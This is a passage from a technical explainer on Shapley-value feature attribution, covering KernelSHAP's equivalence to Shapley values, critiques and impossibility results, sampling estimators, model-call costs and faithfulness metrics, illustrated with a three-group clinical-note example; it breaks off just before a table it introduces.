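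Now compare the totals for two groups, i and j. Masks that keep both count equally towards each total and cancel, which leaves the masks that keep exactly one of them. There are C(M − 2, s − 1) masks of size s that keep i and remove j, so with the simpler weight their weights add up to 1 for each size. There are M − 1 sizes from 1 to M − 1. Setting the two totals equal and solving for the difference between the attributions gives

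φᵢ − φⱼ = 1/(M − 1) × Σ (v(z with i) − v(z with j)) / C(M − 2, t)

The sum runs over the masks z that remove both groups, and t is the number of groups that z keeps. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression, so the regression and the Shapley formula give the same difference between the attributions of any two groups. Because of the constraints, the attributions also have the same sum under both methods, so every attribution is the same.

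For A and C, the masks that remove both are the empty one and B alone. Adding A to the empty mask gives 0.8 and adding C gives 0.2, a difference of 0.6. Adding A to B gives 0.8 and adding C to B gives 0.9, a difference of −0.1. Half the sum of these differences is 0.25, which equals the difference between the Shapley values of A and C, 0.35 − 0.1.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses that this equivalence holds only when the regression uses every mask. When there are too many groups for that, KernelSHAP fits the regression on a sample of masks, so its attributions are estimates of the Shapley values.

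### The tests in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with LIME and with an earlier method that estimates each Shapley value separately by sampling. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. For each number of model calls, they repeated the estimate 200 times and recorded how much one feature's value varied. KernelSHAP needed fewer calls than the sampling method for the same accuracy, particularly with a lasso penalty. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. The test covered only one feature in each of two small models, so it doesn't show how many calls KernelSHAP would save on other models.

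They also asked people to divide credit in two short stories. In the first, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people explained the score of a patient with both symptoms. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1, the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the 3 it subtracts if it comes second. In the other story, three men together earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. They had 5, 4 and 0 right answers, so they earned $5, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Fifty-two people divided this money.

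People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. But the paper compared the methods with the most common answer to each story and did not show how much the answers varied. The second story in particular also favoured SHAP, because it involved dividing a payment, the problem the Shapley value was invented to solve. Both stories measure plausibility, since nobody was trying to find out how an unfamiliar model worked.

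In a third test, each method chose 20% of the pixels to mask in images of a handwritten 8, to try to make a neural network classify them as a 3. Over 20 images, masking the pixels chosen by methods that better approximated Shapley values changed the network's log-odds more.

### One theorem, many Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem holds only for a given value function. Sundararajan and Najmi listed several methods that compute Shapley values for a single prediction but give different results because they remove features differently. They think the uniqueness result is no reason to prefer one of these methods over another.

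Conditional replacement can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from diabetes patients, and the model used only three of them. With conditional replacement based on the training data, the other seven still got credit. If no two patients share a value for any measurement, any one measurement identifies the patient's record. Whichever measurement is added first then gets all the credit, so all ten have the same Shapley value. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

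They recommend a fixed reference value and prove a new uniqueness theorem whose axioms refer to the model itself as well as to v. One axiom says that if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, that feature's attribution must not fall either. Replacing this axiom with another reasonable one, about proportional shares, leads to integrated gradients. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1 and references of 0, the output is 216. Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46, integrated gradients divide it into 180 and 36, and the axioms alone don't show which division is right.

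Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that attributions also depend on the output scale. Switching between a model's probability, its log-odds and its final yes/no decision could change which feature ranked as most important and even the sign of an attribution.

Sarpong and Commey agree that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so people should report those assumptions along with the numbers. This answers much of the objection. The theorem still determines how to summarise v for anyone who wants its properties, but claiming that the resulting attributions are "the" correct ones requires a separate argument for the choice of v.

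### Questions that a fair division does not answer

Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing a score fairly is often the wrong task. Suppose the note in the example mentions the chest pain twice, and either mention or the low blood pressure is enough on its own to produce the 0.7. Each of these three redundant groups now gets 0.233. The chest pain's total share rises from 0.35 to 0.467 and the blood pressure's falls to 0.233, although the patient and the score are the same.

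They show that a similar problem affects tabular data when replacement is conditional and one column exactly copies another. Counting the copy as a separate feature changes the attributions of the other columns too. If the original column is a sensitive attribute and the copy looks harmless, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different numbers.

Grouping the copies solves this, as it did for the income columns, but only if somebody knows about them. Another proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders that put causes before their effects. A column that another column fully determines then gets an attribution of zero, and the remaining attributions don't change. This method gives up symmetry and requires knowing what causes what. Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation.

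Shapley values can also mislead people who want to change a prediction. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. This person might conclude that a higher x would help, but 2 is the highest possible score, and any change to x would lower it. The attribution correctly explains the difference between this person's score and the average, but it doesn't show how changing x would affect the score.

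Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosophy of explanation that raises a different difficulty. Beetles of one species grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. According to the account behind the example, people explaining why a beetle with both mutations has long wings should prefer to mention the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the temperature ranks first, but the mutations still get some credit even though people would leave them out. Leave-One-Out gives the temperature all the credit, so it fits this idea of explanation better, even though it looked worse on the patient's note.

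SHAP values are easy to misuse. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also criticise Shapley values for disagreeing with logical relevance. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They prove that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

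A feature can be logically irrelevant to an output and still have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient has a fever or a rash, each is present in half of all patients independently, and this patient has only a fever. The fever alone guarantees the output, so the absence of a rash is logically irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still −0.125, because learning that a patient has no rash lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5 when the fever is unknown. That seems a reasonable way to report evidence, but someone who wants to know which findings were enough for the decision needs a minimal set of findings that guarantees the output.

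### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a reader can infer from an attribution about the model's behaviour near the input. Its results cover every method that is *complete* (efficient, with the average score as the starting point) and *linear*. A linear method treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

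For a model with one feature, such as heart rate, completeness makes the attribution equal to the patient's score minus the average score. If a patient with a heart rate of 100 scores 0.6 and the average is 0.2, the attribution is 0.4 whether the score is rising, falling or flat around 100. However the model behaves near 100, we can adjust its output at distant heart rates until the average is 0.2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works with many features.

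In the worst case, a reader who uses the attribution to decide between two possible local behaviours can therefore do no better than guess. Under the theorem, the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first behaviour is the true one, plus the guaranteed rate when the second is, cannot exceed 1, which a coin flip also achieves. Errors are also common outside the worst case. In one very simple random family of models, the sign of the attribution was wrong about the direction of the slope for more than a quarter of the models.

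Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

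People do use Shapley values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether a slightly higher heart rate would raise a patient's score, one can run the model on several slightly higher heart rates.

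The theorem assumes numerical features that can vary around their current values and a model flexible enough to behave differently elsewhere. A word that is either present or absent has no nearby values, so the theorem doesn't cover the three-group example. But even in that example, A and B each get 0.35 whether either finding alone is enough or both are necessary, so the attributions don't show what would happen if one were missing.

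*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that such failures do not require a complex model, since a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail. It proposes attributing scores to groups of features instead, just as we made the additive formula exact by combining A and B.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about rankings and checks the proof in the proof language Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof depends on there being different models that perform about equally well. If one model relies on heart rate and an equally accurate one relies on breathing rate, a faithful ranking has to change when a hospital replaces one model with the other.

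## Counting model calls and reducing them

Each added group doubles the number of possible masks, so with more than about a dozen groups, people usually estimate the Shapley values by running KernelSHAP on a sample of masks. The quality of the estimate depends on how many masks they score and how they choose them.

### What each method costs

The number of model calls an attribution needs is the number of masks times the number of calls per mask. Each mask takes one call with a fixed reference value, or one call per row of a background dataset. The table shows the number of calls for an input with 30 groups, using 5,000 masks for LIME (the official library's default for text) and 2,048 for sampled KernelSHAP.

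| Method | Masks | Calls with a fixed reference value | Calls with 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-One-Out | M + 1 | 31 | 3,001 |
| LIME | N | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| KernelSHAP, sampled | N | 2,048 | 204,800 |
| KernelSHAP, exact | 2ᴹ | 1.07 billion | 107 billion |

Sampled KernelSHAP also scores the empty and the full input, which adds two calls, or 101 with 100 background rows. The empty input then takes one call per row, while the full input still takes only one because it has no gaps to fill. For tables, the official LIME library draws one random replacement per mask instead of using every background row, so its 5,000 masks take 5,000 calls, but each score is noisier.

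Storing the score for each mask saves a model call whenever the same mask comes up again. This is safe if the model is deterministic. Delaunay confirmed this for his locally run decision models by sending identical requests and getting identical outputs.

Two different masks can also be guaranteed to give the same score, so the program can compute it once and reuse it. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a table of loan applicants in which age determines a second column, life stage. If the replacement step respects that rule, a mask that keeps age but not life stage gives the same score as the mask that also keeps life stage. One such rule makes a quarter of all masks redundant. Reusing the scores leaves the Shapley values unchanged, but respecting the rule changes them. In the paper's example, life stage had the largest attribution under ordinary KernelSHAP, 0.23, and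 exactly zero when impossible combinations were excluded.

### How sampled KernelSHAP works

The sampled version has five steps:

1. Score the empty input and the full input.
2. Pick a mask size s from 1 to M − 1, with probability proportional to 1/(s(M − s)).
3. Pick at random which s groups to keep, and score that mask.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N masks.
5. Fit the additive formula by least squares, under the same two constraints as the exact version, with every draw counting equally.

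The expression in step 2 is the Shapley kernel's weight for one mask of size s multiplied by the number of masks of that size, with a constant factor omitted. Masks with a large kernel weight are already sampled more often, so the fit in step 5 must not weight them again.

*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and gives a formula for the error based on the residuals of the best additive fit. In the three-group example, where A and B are the redundant findings, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.45/√N for A's attribution and 0.29/√N for C's. After 100 draws, the standard deviation for A is 0.045, and the true value of its attribution is 0.35. If the model is additive, there are no residuals, so the estimate is exact once the masks determine a unique fit.

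To check the formula, they estimated the Shapley values of a four-feature model 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes. By 256 draws, the formula matched the actual spread of the estimates. A program can estimate every term in the formula from the masks it has already scored, so it can report a margin of error without repeating the run.

Residuals can be large. For one yes/no question about pairs of sentences, Delaunay found that the additive formula accounted for a median of only 2.8% of the weighted variation in the probabilities. The median was 33% when the formula was fitted to log-odds instead, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they describe fits to different quantities. When the formula fits a model's output this poorly, attributions need many more masks than one would expect from the number of words.

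### Drawing masks in opposite pairs

A simple improvement is to score each mask together with its opposite, which keeps exactly the groups that the first one removes. In the three-group example, the opposite of keeping only A is keeping B and C. For this pair, the least-squares fit sets A's attribution to the average of what A adds to the empty note (0.7) and what the full note loses without A (0), which is 0.35, the exact Shapley value. For C's pair, both changes are 0.1, so C gets 0.1, and B gets the rest of the total, 0.35. These four masks plus the empty and full notes are enough to remove all sampling error.

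Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values for any model without interactions among three or more input groups, provided the sampled masks determine a unique fit. For such models, we can also get exact Shapley values by averaging each group's Leave-One-Out attribution with the change in output when that group alone is added to the empty input. This takes at most 62 model calls for 30 groups.

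Suppose again that any one of three cues raises the score from 0 to 1. Adding a cue to the empty input raises the score by 1, and removing it from the full input changes nothing, so each pair on its own gives its cue an attribution of 0.5. If the sample contains the pairs for only the first two cues, they get 0.5 each and the third gets 0. The fit gives the correct value of 1/3 for each cue only when the sample contains all three pairs.

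Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, explain why pairing also helps with models like this one. Their method adds terms for combinations of groups to the additive formula, so that it can follow the model more closely. For the three-group example, one such term makes the fit perfect:

g = 0.1 + 0.7 (if A) + 0.7 (if B) + 0.1 (if C) − 0.7 (if both A and B)

To get Shapley values, PolySHAP divides each combination's coefficient equally among its members. A and B each receive −0.35, which leaves each with a value of 0.35. The estimates converge to the true Shapley values whichever combinations the user includes.

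Fumagalli and colleagues then prove that, with paired masks, ordinary KernelSHAP returns exactly the same attributions as PolySHAP with a term for every pair of groups. This holds for any model, given enough masks for both fits. Pairing therefore accounts for all two-way interactions without estimating them, and PolySHAP improves on it only by adding terms for combinations of three groups.

Thirty groups have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The regression needs more masks than it has terms, so a budget of 2,048 masks is enough to include only some of these combinations.

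The paper compares the methods on 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features, taken from tabular models, image classifiers and a sentiment classifier. It uses up to 20,000 masks and reports the results as error curves. With paired masks, including all triples gave the lowest error on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, only a few triples could be included, and the improvement over paired KernelSHAP was modest.

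Only a regression-adjusted estimator by Witter and colleagues came close. It fits boosted decision trees to the scores, computes the trees' Shapley values quickly and exactly, and uses sampling only to estimate the difference between the trees and the model. Most of the tabular tests explained tree-based models, which favours this approach, and the estimator did poorly on one synthetic function that trees fit badly. ProxySPEX, which also starts from trees, beats KernelSHAP mainly when there are fewer than five masks per feature.

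### The unbiased variant and Adalina

Covert and Lee's 2020 paper on improving KernelSHAP left open whether the ordinary sampled estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs. Mayer and Wüthrich answer that it cannot be strictly unbiased, because there is always some chance that the sampled masks do not determine a unique fit. The bias was negligible in their simulations.

Covert and Lee also proposed a variant that is unbiased. It uses the known average of the regression's matrix over all masks in place of the sample's own, so there is no system of equations that could fail. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, reduce it to a weighted average of scores:

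φᵢ ≈ (v(all groups) − v(no groups))/M + average of cᵢ(z) × v(z)

The average is over the drawn masks. If a mask keeps s groups and the sampler picks that size with probability q, then cᵢ(z) is 1/(q × s) when the mask keeps group i and −1/(q × (M − s)) when it removes it. In the three-group example, q is 1/2 for both sizes. Averaging over the six inner masks gives 0.083 for group A, and adding a third of the total rise of 0.8 brings its score to 0.35.

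The drawback of this formula is that it gives noisy attributions, even for a perfectly additive model. It multiplies the scores themselves by numbers as large as 2 and −2 and relies on the products to cancel, whereas ordinary KernelSHAP's error comes from the residuals.

Adalina reduces the noise by subtracting the average score of the drawn masks from every score. Subtracting a constant does not change the Shapley values, but it makes the scores smaller, so the terms that must cancel in the estimate are smaller too. The table shows the effect in the three-group example.

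| Estimator | Standard deviation for A after 100 draws | For C |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased variant | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary KernelSHAP | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| Adalina | about 0.026 | about 0.042 |
| KernelSHAP with paired masks | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested Adalina on tree models for 12 datasets with 32 to 3,072 features, mostly with 1,000 masks per feature. Exact values are quick to compute for trees, so they could measure the error directly. Adalina did consistently well at estimating related quantities such as the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value, a version of the unbiased variant that subtracts an amount proportional to the number of kept groups was sometimes considerably more accurate. This is probably because scores tend to rise steadily as the mask keeps more of the input, and subtracting a constant does not remove that trend.

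Pairing each mask with its opposite always reduces the unbiased variant's error when the scores never change sign, as with probabilities. It can increase the error when a mask and its opposite have scores of different signs, as they often do with log-odds.

### Which mask sizes to sample

Kernel sampling draws many masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. Musco and Witter proposed *leverage-score sampling* instead. The leverage of a data point in a regression measures how strongly the fit could depend on that one point. For KernelSHAP, they showed that a mask's leverage is 1 divided by the number of masks of its size, so sampling by leverage gives every size the same probability. A third sampler takes the geometric mean of the other two. With ten groups, the probabilities are:

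| Groups kept | Kernel | Leverage | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, and likewise 9 | 0.196 | 0.111 | 0.151 |
| 2, and likewise 8 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| 3, and likewise 7 | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| 4, and likewise 6 | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.111 | 0.090 |

Changing the sampler does not change the values being estimated, because the regression reweights the masks to correct for it. With leverage sampling, a mask of size 1 gets a weight of 1.77 and a mask of size 5 gets 0.64, which restores the kernel's proportions.

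Musco and Witter's guarantee, which Fumagalli and colleagues restate and extend to PolySHAP, concerns the fit. Suppose we want the fitted formula's weighted squared error over all 2ᴹ masks to be at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error, with probability 1 − δ. The number of masks this takes grows in proportion to

M × log(M/δ) + M/(εδ)

which is only slightly faster than M itself.

A fit close to the best possible can still leave noticeable errors in the attributions if the best additive formula itself fits poorly. In the three-group example, a fit whose squared error is within 10% of the smallest possible could give A 0.46 and B 0.24 when both should get 0.35.

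Li and colleagues instead compare the samplers by bounding the number of masks that the unbiased variant needs to get the attributions themselves within a given distance of the truth. Their bound for the geometric-mean sampler grows in proportion to M, and their bounds for kernel and leverage sampling grow as M × log M. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the geometric-mean sampler, had constructed a value function on which it does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of √M.

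The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues assume that scores stay within fixed limits however many groups there are, while the scores in the counterexample grow with M. Probabilities and clipped log-odds satisfy the assumption, so the geometric mean has the better guarantee for these scores.

However, the difference is small for most inputs. According to the expression from which Li and colleagues derive their bounds, in the worst case kernel and leverage sampling both need about 13% more masks than the geometric mean with 30 groups, and about 60% more with 1,000.

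The bounds are also far too conservative for setting a budget. For 30 groups and scores between −1 and 1, the geometric-mean bound requires about 300,000 masks to be 95% sure that the total error is below 0.1. With 18 groups or fewer, scoring every possible mask would take fewer model calls than that.

### Avoiding repeated masks

Random draws often repeat masks. With ten groups, 512 draws by kernel weight produce only about 260 different masks on average. With 30 groups, about 535 of 2,048 draws land on the 60 masks that keep or remove a single group. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) compares this to collecting coupons, where each new coupon takes longer to find because most draws repeat ones the collector already has.

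According to Jullum and colleagues, the SHAP library addresses this by including every mask of a given size when random sampling with the same budget would be expected to cover them all, then sampling the rest. In the example with 30 groups and 2,048 masks, it would score each of the 60 masks that keep or remove exactly one group once and have 1,988 left for the other sizes.

Chance also distorts the weights. Two masks of the same size should count equally, but the standard method weights each by how often it came up, so one may count twice as much as the other. Olsen and Jullum replaced these frequencies with a fixed weight:

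p / (1 − (1 − p)ᴸ)

Here p is the probability of drawing the mask in a single draw, and L is the total number of draws. The denominator is the probability of drawing the mask at least once. With ten groups and 200 draws, any particular mask of size 1 is almost certain to appear, so its weight stays close to p. Any particular mask of size 5 has only a 5.5% chance of appearing. If it does appear, its weight is about 18 times its p, because it also stands in for similar masks that were not drawn. The kernel gives the size-1 mask 70 times the weight of the size-5 mask, and the correction reduces that ratio to about 4.

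Jullum and colleagues report that this correction, combined with paired masks, matched standard KernelSHAP's accuracy with 5% to 50% as many masks. Their shapr package includes it.

Aanes avoids repeats by sampling without replacement. His method first works out how many masks of each size to score, then picks that many different ones at random. Its accuracy was similar to shapr's in two tests on life-expectancy data. The main advantage is in the error estimates. The usual bootstrap estimates sampling error by resampling the scored masks to see how much the result varies. Once a run has scored every mask, the attributions have no sampling error, but this bootstrap would still give a nonzero estimate. Aanes uses versions of the bootstrap designed for finite populations, whose estimates shrink to zero in that case.

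Repeats matter most when each score takes a lot of computation. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) rank features by how well a model performs when retrained on a subset of them, so every new mask requires a full training run. For each mask size with 100 or fewer possible masks, their method scores them all, and it uses each score for every feature. The result is not quite the Shapley value, because it gives extra weight to the smallest and largest masks. This may not make the ranking worse. When they measured how much performance fell after removing the top-ranked features, the exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it.

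### Measured running times

In his November 2026 audit, Delaunay timed complete explanations on a single consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The model being explained classified messages as prompt injections or harmless requests, and each explanation used 512 masks.

| Model | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Five fast decision models (0.4 to 9 billion parameters) | 13 to 54 seconds |
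| Gemma4-8B, one-token answers | 71 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one-token answers | 135 seconds |
| Nimble-9B, a slower decision model | 290 seconds |

Parameter count doesn't predict speed well. One of the fast models has the same 9 billion parameters as Nimble, but it answers a single query in about 60 milliseconds, while Nimble takes about 340. Delaunay attributes such differences to the architecture and the software that serves the model. A general-purpose model restricted to one token can be faster to explain than a slow decision model.

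Masking is impractical when the model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 18.5 seconds per answer this way on pairs of sentences and 28.6 seconds on the prompt-injection messages. Scoring 512 masks one after another would take more than two and a half hours for a sentence pair and about four hours for a prompt-injection message.

We can use the same measurements to convert the table's call counts into running times. The fastest decision model handled 51 requests per second with four requests running at once. At that rate, with 30 groups, Leave-One-Out takes less than a second, sampled KernelSHAP with 100 background rows takes a little over an hour, and exact KernelSHAP with a fixed reference value takes eight months.

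Testing an attribution requires more model calls. Delaunay also removed and restored the words one at a time in ranked order to measure how the score changed, and the full procedure took about 120,000 calls per model for 100 inputs.

### How many masks a stable ranking takes

Delaunay checked whether 512 masks were enough by comparing smaller runs with a run of 1,024. The table shows the rank correlation between each smaller run's word ranking and the ranking from the 1,024-mask run, where 1 means the same order.

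| Method | 128 masks | 256 masks | 512 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.621 | 0.730 | 0.793 |
| KernelSHAP on probabilities | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.645 | 0.790 | 0.862 |

These are averages over ten inputs to one small model, for questions with several possible answers. On yes/no questions, the correlations at 512 masks were 0.781 for LIME and 0.814 for KernelSHAP on probabilities.

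Delaunay considers 512 masks a good compromise between accuracy and computation. The correlation treats all words alike, so it also falls when words with attributions near zero swap places, which hardly matters to a reader. But doubling the number of masks to 1,024 also changed some of the words that a reader would see highlighted. The top fifth of the words overlapped by 84% for KernelSHAP on probabilities and 77% for LIME. The ranking from 1,024 masks is also an estimate, and its distance from the exact ranking is unknown.

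The number of masks needed depends on the input. When a model relies on a few words that interact little, it may need far fewer masks, as ContextCite showed by using only a small number.

### Using a smaller model for long texts

Two methods from 2026 make long documents cheaper to explain by bringing small proxy models, which AttriBoT uses for Leave-One-Out, to LIME.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the hosted model only once, to get its response. An open model with 8 billion parameters then computes how likely that response is under each masked prompt, and a LIME-style regression turns the results into attributions. The proximity weights depend on how far masking moves the text in the open model's representation of words and their positions, not just on how many groups a mask removes.

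They compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which sends every masked prompt to the hosted model, here GPT-4o-mini. Both methods used 60 masks on each of 50 short questions, and Picov and Goru had labelled the five most influential words in each question by hand. The chance that a labelled word ranked above an unlabelled one was 0.56 for RoPE-LIME and 0.43 for gSMILE. Random ranking would give 0.5, so neither method did well, though RoPE-LIME did better with fewer calls to the hosted model.

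On 418 questions about Wikipedia articles, with sentences as groups, RoPE-LIME beat Leave-One-Out at every text length. For texts of 9 to 11 sentences, for example, it scored 0.62 on the same measure, against 0.50 for Leave-One-Out. The comparison is biased towards RoPE-LIME, because Picov and Goru tried many sampling settings and reported the best one for each length on the same questions. RoPE-LIME's number of masks grows slightly faster than Leave-One-Out's, so the saving comes from using a cheaper model. Picov and Goru describe the number of masks as growing with the logarithm of the number of sentences, but their formula multiplies that logarithm by a second factor, which in the best settings equalled the number of sentences for all but the shortest texts.

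Both tests measure plausibility, so neither shows whether GPT-4o-mini relied on the same parts of the prompt as the open model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, use the proxy only to narrow the search. They start from the example of a 6,000-word contract and a question about which state's law governs it. With 1,000 masks, LIME has far fewer measurements than words, so the regression cannot separate the words that matter from the rest. Focus-LIME proceeds in stages:

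1. Split the document into paragraphs and run LIME on them with the proxy.
2. Keep the highest-scoring paragraphs, split them into sentences and run LIME again.
3. Continue until the remaining text is short enough.
4. Run LIME on the words of that text with the target model, leaving the rest of the document in place.

The Focus-LIME paper tested this on yes/no questions about contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as the target models. Each explanation's score was the average effect on the target's output of removing the top-ranked words. With GPT-4o on the contracts, Focus-LIME scored 0.48. Plain LIME with 1,000 masks scored 0, as did an explanation computed entirely on the proxy with 10,000 masks. When GPT-4o did the narrowing itself, the score was 0.49, so using the proxy for that stage lowered the score by only 0.01.

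Both baselines scored exactly 0 for both target models and both kinds of document, which suggests that the measure is too coarse to register small effects. The zeros still show that neither baseline could find the decisive words among thousands.

Leaving the rest of the document in place brings back the weakness of Leave-One-Out. If A and B are in different paragraphs and only A's paragraph is selected, B is present in every masked input and A gets a score of zero. When a document repeats a fact, the selected text should include every copy of it.

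### Choosing the number of masks

No formula gives the right N in advance, because it depends on how the groups interact in the particular model and input. Doubling the budget until the ranking stops moving is a simple way to find it:

1. Work out 2ᴹ. If that many calls is affordable, score every mask and skip the rest. Ten groups take only 1,024.
2. Otherwise, score a first sample of paired masks, at least a few times as many as there are groups, and store the results.
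3. Fit the formula and note the ranking of the groups that will appear in the explanation, such as the top five.
4. Double the number of masks by adding new ones to those already scored, then fit the formula again.
5. Stop when the top groups and the signs of their attributions have stayed the same through two doublings in a row.

The stored scores can be reused, so reaching 2,048 masks requires scoring only 2,048 in total. The shapr package can do this automatically, adding masks in rounds until its estimates converge.

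Each doubled sample contains the previous one, so successive rankings agree more than independent ones would. A stricter check is to split the final masks into two halves, keeping each mask in the same half as its opposite, and fit each half separately. If the two fits give different top groups, the full sample is not enough to identify the top group reliably.

In the three-group example, A and B have identical Shapley values, so unpaired sampling will keep swapping their order however many masks we score. The order of A and C is much easier to establish. After 100 unpaired draws, the gap of 0.25 between them is already about four times its standard deviation of 0.06. If two groups keep changing places while their attributions move closer together, it is better to report them as tied than to double the number of masks again.

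## Measuring whether an attribution is faithful

More masks make a ranking stable, but a stable ranking can still misrepresent the model. Nobody knows the true importance of each input group to a large model's output, so researchers can't check the ranking directly. Instead, they change the input again and compare the model's response with what the attribution implies. They have proposed many such tests, which often disagree.

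### Removing or keeping the top-ranked groups

The most common tests use only the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of them in 2020:

comprehensiveness = average over k of [v(all groups) − v(all except the top k)]

sufficiency = average over k of [v(all groups) − v(only the top k)]

Comprehensiveness is high if the model needed the top-ranked groups. Sufficiency is low if those groups alone are enough to maintain the score.

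A *deletion curve* plots the score as groups disappear one at a time, most important first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, summarise it by its average height:

deletion area = (1/L) × Σ v(all except the top k), for k from 1 to L

L is the largest number of groups removed, and a low area is good. An *insertion curve* starts from the empty input and adds the top-ranked groups back, so a high area is good. The German research centre DFKI notes in its online catalogue of explanation measures that inserting groups from the top of a ranking uses the same masks as deleting them from the bottom.

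In the three-group example, KernelSHAP ranks the two alarming findings first (A, B, C). Leave-One-Out and LIME with a width of 0.25 rank the clammy skin first (C, A, B). A and B are tied in both rankings, so their order relative to each other is arbitrary.

| Measure | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | 0 | 0.1 | High |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | High |
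| Sufficiency, k = 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Low |
| Sufficiency, k = 2 | 0.1 | 0 | Low |
| Deletion area | 0.40 | 0.57 | Low |
| Insertion area | 0.83 | 0.67 | High |

KernelSHAP's order has the better areas, but the other order scores better on comprehensiveness with one group and on sufficiency with two. As in the ContextCite tests, no ranking can beat Leave-One-Out when the test removes only one group. Deletion and insertion also favor different orders. A, B, C is the best order for deletion, because the score doesn't fall until both redundant findings are removed. For insertion, A, C, B does even better, at 0.87, because B adds nothing once A is present.

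The values of k therefore affect the result. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, while Delaunay uses 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For a 20-word input, the first set removes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. The second set removes 1, 2, 4 and 10, so removing the top word alone accounts for a quarter of the result.

Sufficiency can be negative. When Delaunay kept only the top-ranked words of triage notes, a small model's average confidence was higher than on the full notes. The other words may have been lowering its confidence, or the model may react strongly to very short notes.

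### Comparing predicted and actual changes

A second group of tests uses the sizes of the attributions. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses the *faithfulness estimate*, a correlation from −1 to 1 between the attributions and the changes in the prediction when features are altered. A related measure, *Sensitivity-n*, removes random sets of n features and correlates the sets' total attributions with the resulting drops in the score.

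The choice of n, the number of inputs removed at once, can reverse which method appears more faithful. Removing A, B or C alone lowers the example's score by 0, 0 and 0.1. The correlation with these drops is +1 for Leave-One-Out and −1 for KernelSHAP. Removing the pairs AB, AC and BC lowers the score by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the correlation is then −1 for Leave-One-Out and +1 for KernelSHAP.

*Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with a squared error. For masks, it becomes

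infidelity = average of [(sum of φᵢ over the removed groups) − (v(all groups) − v(z))]²

where the average runs over whatever masks the user chooses. Lower is better. If we remove only A, KernelSHAP's attribution predicts a drop of 0.35, the actual drop is 0, and the squared error is 0.1225. The table gives the averages for three choices of masks.

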